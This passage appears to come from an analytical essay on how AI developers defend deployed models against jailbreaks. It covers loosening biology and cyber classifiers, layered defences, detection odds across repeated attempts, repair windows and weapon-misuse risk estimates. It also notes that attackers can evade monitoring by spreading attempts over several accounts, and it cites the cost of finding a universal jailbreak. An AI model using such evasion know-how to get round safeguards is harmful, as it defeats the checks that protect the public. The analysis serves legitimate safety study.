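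Developers then adjust that margin after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that blocks of all kinds fell by about a further 55% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which came out in November. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. The drop in blocks isn't enough to confirm this, because blocks fall both when a classifier stops fewer harmless requests and when it misses more attacks.

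OpenAI started cautiously with GPT-5.6 too. It reports in the system card that the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that it plans to reduce the friction for harmless users as it learns from real use.

### Effort in place of a bound

The worst-case constraint requires every prompt to stay within the limit, but the developers of these deployed systems accept that some will exceed it. They try to make those prompts hard to find, catch attackers while they are searching, and fix the weakness soon afterwards. OpenAI's description of Astra lists refusals, classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption as separate layers.

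The more attempts an attack takes, the more likely it is to be detected. If monitoring detects each attempt independently with probability $q$, an attacker who needs $n$ attempts goes undetected with probability $(1-q)^n$. At $q=1\%$, an attacker who needs 17 attempts goes undetected 84% of the time, and one who needs 500 does so 0.7% of the time. A defence can therefore be useful even if an unlimited attacker always beats it, as long as it makes the attack long. However, attackers can lower the effective $q$ by spreading attempts over several accounts.

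Repair limits how long a jailbreak stays useful. If attackers take 30 days on average to find a new one and the developer takes two days to close it, the system is vulnerable about 6% of the time. If repair also takes 30 days, it is vulnerable half the time. Repair only works for models that the developer hosts, because the developer cannot fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

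The approach also needs a way to decide which jailbreaks to repair first. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity.

### When raising the effort is enough

Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert trying to make a weapon gains little from one successful answer. Such a person would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions in a long process, and could not easily tell wrong answers from right ones. In their example, each step has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer, based on the most successful participant's six answers out of ten. A ten-step process then has a $0.6^{10}\approx0.6\%$ chance of getting detailed answers throughout. The real chance could be much higher, because the steps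 may not be independent and a patient attacker can retry the ones that failed.

The argument is stronger for harms that add up gradually, such as fraud. If a jailbreak helps someone write convincing scam messages, the damage depends on how many they send before the developer notices. Halving either the number of successful attempts or the time the developer takes to fix the jailbreak roughly halves the damage. Scammers also have other tools, so a jailbreak that costs more than it earns is unlikely to attract many of them.

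For the most severe harms, the first success may cause most of the damage, and a later repair cannot undo it. An attacker also needs to find a universal jailbreak only once. Thirty hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for one amateur, but if the expert publishes the result, everyone else can use it without repeating that work until the developer responds. A well-funded group could afford many times FAR.AI's $14,200. It could also choose the least protected model that is capable enough, in which case the safeguards on better-protected models make no difference.

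Even a very low success rate may be too high if enough people try. Suppose 10,000 people a year seriously attempt to get help with a weapon that could kill thousands, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of getting everything they need. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% per year.
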